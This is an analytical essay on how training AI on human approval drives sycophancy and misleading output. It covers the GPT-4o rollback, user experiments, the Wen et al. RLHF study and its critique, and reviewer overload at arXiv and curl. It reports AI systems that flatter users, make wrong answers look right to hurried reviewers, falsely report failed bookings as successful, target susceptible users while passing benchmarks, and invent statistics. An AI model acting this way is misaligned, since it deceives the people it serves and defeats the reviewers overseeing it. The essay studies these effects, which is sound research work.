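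Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

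The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that several of the changes may have combined to cause the sycophancy. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

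An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights of training signals can make training favor agreement. Suppose the main signal scores correcting the user one point higher than agreeing, while user ratings score agreeing two points higher than correcting. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and ratings have 20%, correcting leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, agreeing leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Training now favors agreement even though neither signal has become worse.

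OpenAI used users' approval both to train the update and to decide whether to release it. The company says that users' positive response decided the release, but its account of how the thumbs-up signal affected the model is a best guess. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that it would block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

### How agreement affects users

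*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments with 2,405 people that sycophancy made users trust an assistant more, so their ratings may not help to correct it. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with an AI model, which the researchers had set either to endorse the participant's actions or to disapprove of them.

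People who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute, read a single reply and then wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an endorsing one.

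Whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like did not significantly change these effects on judgement. Telling participants that the reply came from a person made no significant difference either, though they rated supposedly human replies more highly. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as support, so the gap between the two groups could come partly from the disapproving model making people more critical of themselves.

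Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral model with any language that affirmed the user edited out. In one of their studies, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

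The team also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants given an AI model discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. By the end, users of the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. Their satisfaction with their real social interactions averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral model. They did not spend less time with other people, and they were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral model. The effects were small, and the researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical support could be harmful.

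Two further studies suggest that users like agreement only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one language model with instructions to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic, and with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model finished with the right one 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions, and 9% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

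About 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. In the discussions, they rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Yet neither sycophantic version got better ratings than the version without special instructions, which was already fairly sycophantic. The final emails were about equally good in every group. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether users disliked being contradicted or disliked how the accuracy-first version did it.

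*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers the strongest evidence against alarm. In the study, 1,500 people were each given a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an AI model before deciding, and others did not.

The ordinary model was sycophantic and raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who talked to it ended up closer together in their views than people who decided alone, and they became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The model's information probably outweighed its bias, since even a one-sided adviser can mention something the user hadn't considered. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the model would push people further apart.

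Making the model more sycophantic weakened this moderating effect but did not quite reverse it. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of agreement users like best.

These results are mostly consistent, given what each study compared. People prefer support to disapproval, and a default assistant to a stricter one, but they don't seem to want more agreement than current assistants give. If so, training on their approval would put little pressure on developers to make assistants more sycophantic, but would work against attempts to make them less so. The GPT-4o update is a partial exception, since users in the trial apparently liked a model that was too sycophantic. Their first impressions may have been more favorable than their opinion after longer use.

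### Whose perception counts

Much of the research on sycophancy involves no users. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that none had measured how people perceive the behaviour. Instead, researchers had given models a description of an invented user, asked "Are you sure?", planted misleading words or images, or had another language model grade the answers. A model that changes its answer when challenged may simply have been unsure of it. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", unless a study asks people what they perceive.

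This criticism applies to some of the evidence above, including the automated tests of reward models by Shapira and colleagues. Their central claim still holds, because whether an answer endorses a false belief doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the answer. Testing whether users like or trust such answers does require human participants, which the 2026 experiments had.

Part of the dispute is about what "sycophancy" means. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes a growing distinction between substantive sycophancy, in which a model's judgement shifts towards the user's, and social sycophancy, such as excessive praise or validation. A model can praise a user warmly without changing its verdict, and whether the praise is excessive depends on the situation.

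*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy as people perceive it. In the study, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and someone else and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Readers thought better of excited chatbots and worse of obsequious ones, but their view of uncritical agreement was mixed. Training on approval might therefore remove the flattery that people notice and leave much of the agreement in place.

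Some users notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions of ChatGPT, quotes a user who could no longer trust ChatGPT's evaluation of anything, though others valued the support. But someone reading another person's conversation, or complaining about a chatbot online, can spot sycophancy more easily than someone who has just been told they are right. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only repeated their view.

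## When approval rises without better answers

Besides agreeing with the user, an answer can win undeserved approval by looking like good work. A developer with ten minutes to check four hundred lines of an agent's code can't follow every line, so she looks for things that usually accompany good code, such as a clear summary, sensible variable names and a few passing tests. These cues are reasonable, because people who write careless code often write careless summaries. But training that rewards her approval also rewards the cues, and an agent may learn to write clear summaries much more easily than correct code.

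### What a hurried judge rewards

The approval rate depends on how many answers are right and on how well the judge can tell:

approval rate = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Here c is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers the judge approves, and f is the share of wrong answers she approves. Suppose half the answers are right, and she approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Her approval rate is 60%. Training could raise it to 72.5% by increasing the share of right answers to about 81%. It could also do so by making the wrong answers convincing enough that she approves 65% of them, with half the answers still wrong. A company that sees only the approval rate can't tell which has happened.

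Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises a system's chance of approval by a − f, which is 40 percentage points at the start. Once she approves 65% of wrong answers, the gain is only 15 points, so making mistakes more convincing weakens the incentive to avoid them. If she had time to catch nine wrong answers in ten, the gain would be 70 points.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three measures of an answer: whether it is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and what score it gets from a reward model trained to imitate such people. Many outputs that a reward model wrongly scores highly look absurd to people, who reject them. People give undeserved approval only if they share the reward model's weakness, which is plausible because the reward model was trained on people's judgments.

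### Paid raters and users

Companies usually pay raters for the judgements used in RLHF. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing interest in training on users' own feedback instead, such as thumbs-up clicks. Users provide this feedback for free, and companies already have a commercial interest in satisfying them.

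The two kinds of feedback differ most in how much information the system can get about the person judging its answers. A rater usually compares answers in someone else's conversation, which gives the system no information about her, so training can favour only what sways raters on average. A user reveals her worries and opinions as she types, and an assistant with a memory may draw on months of earlier conversations. Training on users' ratings can therefore favour answers that sway only certain people. Raters who hold the conversations themselves are closer to users in this respect.

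A company also has more control over raters than over users. It can tell raters to check facts, pay them to take longer and compare their verdicts with an expert's, but it can do little about a user who clicks without much thought. Users have the advantage of experiencing the consequences of an answer, though many rate it before they know what those are. The developer may give a thumbs-up and discover days later that the payment form charges some customers twice.

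Evidence about one kind of feedback may therefore not apply to the other. For example, user ratings probably contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but that episode is weak evidence about training on paid raters' choices.

### A test with timed reviewers

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write short programs. For each model, people then judged 250 outputs from before RLHF and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which.

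For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and could see both the passage and the model's argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so finishing one in time would have required reading several times faster than most people can. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

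The researchers tried two reward models on the reading task. They had trained a general one on users' choices from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Mistaken verdicts, before → after |
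|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved. To compare wrong answers fairly, the researchers counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the task-specific setting, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

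Reviewers seemed to try as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on programs produced after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540). If a company had monitored review time, as some researchers suggest, it would not have noticed that reviewers were judging outputs less accurately.

Every reviewer on a task had the same time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this could have been prevented by giving them more time. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people with no time limit, which suggests that time helps. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not vary the reviewers' skill, and that they asked reviewers only whether an answer was right or wrong.

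### Stories that the models never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), had intended to build on this experiment. When they reran the reading task, they noticed that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then found two serious problems in the code.

The code cut the model's input to 482 tokens during training, so the model usually received only the beginning of a story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it had no good way to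 recognise a right answer. In the equation above, a and f would be nearly equal for such a judge, so being right would barely increase the reward, and training could mainly teach the model to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They switched to a newer model that could process long texts, gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy and reward then rose together during RLHF, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.) In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed around 50%, the level expected from guessing.

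They also kept the newer model but took the stories away again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which confirms that access to the story made a large difference. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original setup. The missing stories may therefore explain only part of the original result, although Chandna and colleagues say at one point that they explain all of it. The choice of model or the instruction to reason first probably mattered too. A reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance is still a milder version of the same problem.

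Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the original human study, so nobody has measured how often reviewers would accept wrong answers from the repaired model. They also did not rerun the task-specific setting, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, though they expect it to have the same flaw because that reward model was not given the story either. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, but they did not train a model without these limits. A single run of the repaired reading experiment took about three days on eight high-end processors, a lot for their academic budget.

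The original researchers replied that the missing information was deliberate, since people with little time cannot check a long text either. This is a fair defence of restricting the reward model, although the paper does not mention the restriction. It is less convincing for the model being trained, because a company that wants a reading assistant is unlikely to withhold the story from it, even though a hurried reviewer may skip most of the text.

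Reviewers did accept more wrong answers from these particular models after training, with no less effort. But the training was unusual enough that the results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They are better evidence about a narrower case, in which the system cannot do the task well and the person or model supplying the reward lacks the information that would expose a mistake. This could happen outside a laboratory, since a developer who approves the payment fix from its summary alone is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the story. How common such approvals are in companies' training data is unknown.

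### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, co-led the 2024 work on user feedback, which used simulated users to test what happens when some people reward bad answers.

In those experiments, Williams and colleagues started with a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost every test conversation. It talked about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics with users played by another language model, which also supplied the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

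When the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the assistant learned to give such answers within a few rounds. It encouraged people to go ahead with plans that would hurt them, and it told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. The users could not see that the booking had failed, so the assistant lost approval only if it admitted the failure.

Not every user would reward encouragement to do something harmful, so the researchers repeated the conversations about personal problems with a mixed population, in which only some users did. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the assistant learned to recognise them from the information it had about them. It gave them harmful answers and continued to give everyone else appropriate ones. It learned to do this without being programmed to, because treating the two groups differently earned more approval than treating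 them alike.

Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If an assistant misbehaves with 2% of users and an auditor reads 50 conversations at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them involves an affected user (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). The auditor would need to read about 150 conversations to bring that chance below 5%, and would still have to recognise the problem. On standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and in the 2% case there was no difference.

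Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on the public tests, so they looked safer than they were. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the false reports of success, but the assistant learned a less obvious way to avoid the bad rating, steering users away from booking at all.

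The lack of real users considerably limits the findings. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful answers, so the experiments show the effect of training on such feedback but not how common it is. They describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The models were small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but the re-examination has since weakened that support. However, their central argument about minorities requires only that a few users reward answers that are bad for them and that the system can identify those users.

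### How far a model can move people

None of this work measures how strongly a capable model can steer a real person's judgement. Research on political persuasion offers a rough guide. Researchers instruct the models in these studies to argue, so the results do not show what training on approval produces, but they do suggest how much influence such training could give a model.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, moved participants 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did.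 The models moved participants 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

The advantage seems to have come from volume. A typical reply from a model had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's had 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up had almost nothing to do with how much of what they heard was false.

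This fits the idea that people under time pressure treat quantity as a sign of quality. Hackenburg and colleagues point out other possible explanations. Each claim might persuade a little on its own, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) link persuasion and approval more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against it. Training on those ratings would have rewarded the misleading model. But instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later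 corrections reversed the change in belief.

The models' persuasive effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

The strongest evidence that covert steering has limits comes from an eight-week field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot. Some got one that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others got an ordinary chatbot, and a third group got an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard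 deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The lack of visible effects outside experiments supports both views. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reasons that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, signs of it should have appeared by now, and he finds none.

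These limits protect voters better than they protect reviewers. A developer who must approve a change before her agent can continue is already looking at what the agent has written, so the agent does not have to attract her attention. She may also have no settled view of the database change, whereas participants in the field experiment started with an opinion on the policy. Her approval takes effect at once, even if the persuasion wears off in a month. Hackenburg and colleagues observed a similar pattern in donations. Participants who had just talked to a model gave far more of a £1 bonus to charity than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser, but when they received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

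The developer has a defence that voters mostly lack, because she can run the code. If a payment form is broken, a test she wrote herself can reveal that however persuasive the summary is. But she needs time to write the test, and it has to cover the broken part.

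## Many systems, one audience and one review queue

The developer with the broken payment form may be using several AI systems. One company's agent writes the code, another's checks it, and a third company's assistant offers to explain the result. The companies compete for her subscription, which affects how much effort each puts into winning her approval. She also has only one afternoon for all three products, so time spent on one can leave too little for the others.

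### What rivals spend on a fixed prize

Economists describe competition for something that only one rival can have as a *contest*. In the standard model, n equal rivals each choose how much to spend on winning a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. A rival that spends x while the others together spend y expects to gain

V × x / (x + y) − x.

Spending a little more pays for itself until V × y / (x + y)² falls to 1. If all n rivals spend the same amount, y is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

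x = V(n − 1) / n².

Together they spend V(n − 1) / n. For a prize of 100, this gives:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As rivals join, each spends less, but their total spending approaches the value of the prize. Two rivals would both do better if they agreed to spend 12.5 each, because each would still win half the time and gain 37.5 instead of 25. But either one could then raise its gain to almost 42 by spending about 23, so the agreement needs something to enforce it.

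In the model, the rivals are identical, choose at the same time, care only about their average gain and cannot recover what they spend. The prize stays the same size, and spending buys chances, as in a raffle. If the highest spender always won, rivals would on average spend the whole prize, and if luck mattered more, they would spend less. AI companies differ in size and their market is growing, so the percentages illustrate a tendency and don't predict any company's budget.

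The developer gets better code if the companies spend their 90 on making it correct. If they spend it on summaries that win approval without improving the code, she gains nothing and loses the time it takes to read them. A customer who can tell good work from bad gives companies a reason to spend on good work.

AI can increase the amount of material without changing what anyone spends. Suppose rivals compete by producing pages, and each page costs c. They spend as much as before and produce V(n − 1) / (nc) pages in total. If AI halves the cost of a page, the audience gets twice as many pages to read.

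Adding rivals also affects which messages win, even if nobody changes how they write. Suppose 5% of messages contain a striking false claim, and these always beat honest ones. A message with a false claim then wins about 10% of the time with two rivals and about 40% with ten. But a reader with ten answers can notice that one disagrees with the other nine, and a rival may have reason to point out the mistake.

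### Training on simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training models to win over audiences makes them less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

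For each source text, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each persona chose the message it preferred. The simpler of two training methods trained the model on the message with the most votes. The other, called *text feedback*, also trained it to predict the reasons the personas gave.

Models trained with text feedback won 50.5% to 57.5% of choices against their untrained versions, depending on the model and the task. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new source texts per task for several kinds of harm. The table shows the share it flagged before and after this training, with the relative change in brackets.

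| Task and harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |

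The relative changes sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation means about four more pitches in 1,024. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but from a low base. The same training made Llama's posts more accurate by this measure.

A message counts as "disinformation" here if it contains a number that isn't in its source. A trained version of Qwen or Llama, for example, wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article put the toll at at least 78. This test counts small slips together with invented statistics, and misses false claims that contain no numbers. El and Zou checked each of their five detectors by hand on 20 messages, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent. Many of the rates in the table are no higher than that.

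The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the character biographies with simple profiles of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the models became about as successful as before or more so. Across both models and training methods, populist language and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19% and 18%, while election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. Winning over an audience therefore does not always require an increase in every type of harm.

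To test whether the gains carried over to real people, the researchers showed participants pairs of sales pitches, one from Llama before training and one from Llama after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. The statistical test treated the choices as independent, although the same 38 people made them all, so the result is less certain than the test implies. The researchers asked only which pitch would make people more likely to buy the product, so the answers show that the trained model was more persuasive, but not whether false claims were the reason.

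### Competition or ordinary preference training?

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but their experiment does not isolate competition as the cause. The same model wrote both messages in each training pair, and the researchers trained that model on the winner. This is much like ordinary training on human preferences, except that a language model replaces the human raters. A company with no competitors could train an assistant the same way and might get the same increase in invented numbers.

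To separate the two, researchers would need a comparison in which only the rivalry changes. For example, they could train one model on an audience's ratings of single messages and another on the same audience's choices between rival messages, with equal amounts of data. They could also train a model against an opponent that keeps learning, or vary the number of opponents. El and Zou always used two messages, so their results can't be used to test what the contest model predicts about larger numbers of rivals.

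Competition might matter more through companies' decisions than through training. A company whose honest pitches keep losing might train harder on customers' choices or drop a check that slows it down. El and Zou warn of such a race to the bottom, but no company in their experiment faces these decisions.

OpenAI refused to let El and Zou train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks. A rule like this binds every customer of the service, so no campaign that uses it has to hold back alone. Campaigns can still train open models, as El and Zou did. The researchers also point out that real audiences can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

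### Review as a commons

Rivals in a contest spend their own effort, but someone who adds work to a shared review queue mostly uses other people's time. The queue is a *commons*, a resource that many people can draw on and that each has reason to overuse. The submitter gets the whole benefit of one more item, while the reviewers spend time on it and everyone else in the queue waits longer.

Suppose one reviewer can check ten database changes an hour. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, the average time from submission to verdict is

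1 / (capacity − arrivals) hours.

If two agents each send a reviewer four changes an hour, a verdict takes half an hour on average. If a third agent adds 1.5 changes an hour, the average rises to two hours. The third agent supplies less than a sixth of the changes but makes everyone wait four times as long. If ten or more changes arrive every hour, the queue grows without limit. These figures hold only if the reviewer keeps checking each change properly, and in practice she may start to hurry.

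Sharing also weakens a company's incentive to save the reviewer's time. A company could penalize long reports in its agent's reward, but if ten companies' agents use the reviewer's time equally, roughly nine tenths of the time saved will benefit the other companies' agents. Even a company that measured the reviewer's fatigue accurately would have too little reason to reduce it.

Good records of several companies' agents overloading one reviewer are hard to find. In the best-documented queues, people fill the queue with the help of AI, and the AI systems are not trying to avoid scrutiny.

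### Two papers a month

Researchers use the online repository arXiv to share papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators with expertise in each field check that a paper is in the right category and meets basic scholarly standards. Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit at most two new papers in a calendar month and have at most three active submissions at once.

Boboris (2026) explains arXiv's reasons in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Before AI, the effort of writing limited in practice how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators restrained the few people who went well above that pace. This effort had, in effect, protected the moderators' time. AI has greatly reduced it, so arXiv introduced the new limit as a stopgap while it works out better rules and tools.

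| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 (first month of the limit) | 42,152 |

The first three figures come from arXiv's statement and the last from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions took eight years to double, then only two years to double again. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

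In a statement reported by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This can delay other authors' good papers by days or weeks. Moderators have seen more papers with little content and more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers.

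Several earlier measures had not stopped the growth. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

Submissions rose by another 4% in the first month of the limit, but this doesn't show that the limit failed. October is a day longer than September, and submissions might have risen more without the limit. The limit affects only people who would have sent more than two papers, so it can't slow growth that comes from new authors. It is also partly meant to share moderators' time more fairly, which the total number of papers doesn't measure. Better measures would be how many papers the most prolific submitters now send and how long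 everyone else waits.

The limit is also easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns submitting. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them.

Avasthi (2026), in a post drafted with help from the AI model Claude, objects that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record each month. She argues that someone who uses AI tools or automated laboratories can get from a question to a result in days, and that the work is still human science. A limit on submissions does treat a prolific good researcher like a prolific bad one, but moderators' time was already limiting how quickly papers appeared. The new rule shifts the delay from everyone to the most prolific submitters.

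Avasthi also points out that rejected papers count towards the limit of two. This is hard on an author whose good paper the moderators wrongly reject. It also gives authors a reason to send their best work and not to split one study into several papers, because each submission now uses up one of the two.

### Vulnerability reports

Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can use and inspect, face a similar queue. Somebody has to check each reported vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) before fixing it. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) relays a warning from authors at the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, that AI coding tools create more review work for maintainers while many projects lack reliable funding.

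In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partner organisations access to its Mythos model to find vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company describes its human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck, so the first queue formed inside Anthropic, before most findings had reached a maintainer.

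This makes the fix rate easy to misread. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a fix rate of 0.6%, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) shows that, as of September, Anthropic had reported 2,096 of its 26,153 findings to maintainers. The 202 fixes at that point came to about one in ten of the reported flaws.

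KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and found that part of the criticism is sound and part relies on a reading the figures don't support. The public records also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a free service Anthropic launched on 8 October that sends AI-written reports to open-source projects without a human check. This gets around Anthropic's bottleneck by leaving the checking to maintainers. Projects have to opt in, so their maintainers have more control over the load than arXiv's moderators do. VulnCheck reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities,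 though some of the 19 may still have described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes how the problem changed at curl, which he maintains. At first, many AI-written reports were worthless. One described a function that didn't exist and a crash that had never happened. The project had been paying people who found real flaws, but stopped doing so on 1 February 2026. In the contest model, removing the prize should end the effort to win it. Reports still came back in large numbers, and this time most were of high quality. People may report flaws for credit or to make the software safer, and AI has made reports so easy to produce that even a small reward may be enough.

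According to Stenberg, each report takes hours or days to assess, and higher-quality reports take longer. If a maintainer can dismiss a fabricated report in 15 minutes, ten of them take two and a half hours. Ten plausible reports that need four hours each take 40 hours, a full working week. That week may be well spent if it uncovers serious flaws.

Duplicate reports are harder to justify. Several people run the same AI tools on the same code and find the same flaw. They may not know about each other's reports, because projects usually keep security reports private until they have a fix. The first report is useful, but the maintainer still has to read the rest to recognise them as copies. VulnCheck counts 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's findings.

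People and companies decided to run the tools and send the results, and none of these accounts suggests that the AI models were trying to exhaust reviewers or that training had rewarded them for it. A tired maintainer may wrongly dismiss a real flaw, so the person reporting it usually doesn't benefit from reviewer fatigue, whereas the adversary in Turan's simulated attack depends on it. Vulnerability reports are evidence that AI output can exceed oversight capacity even when no system is trying to influence its reviewers.

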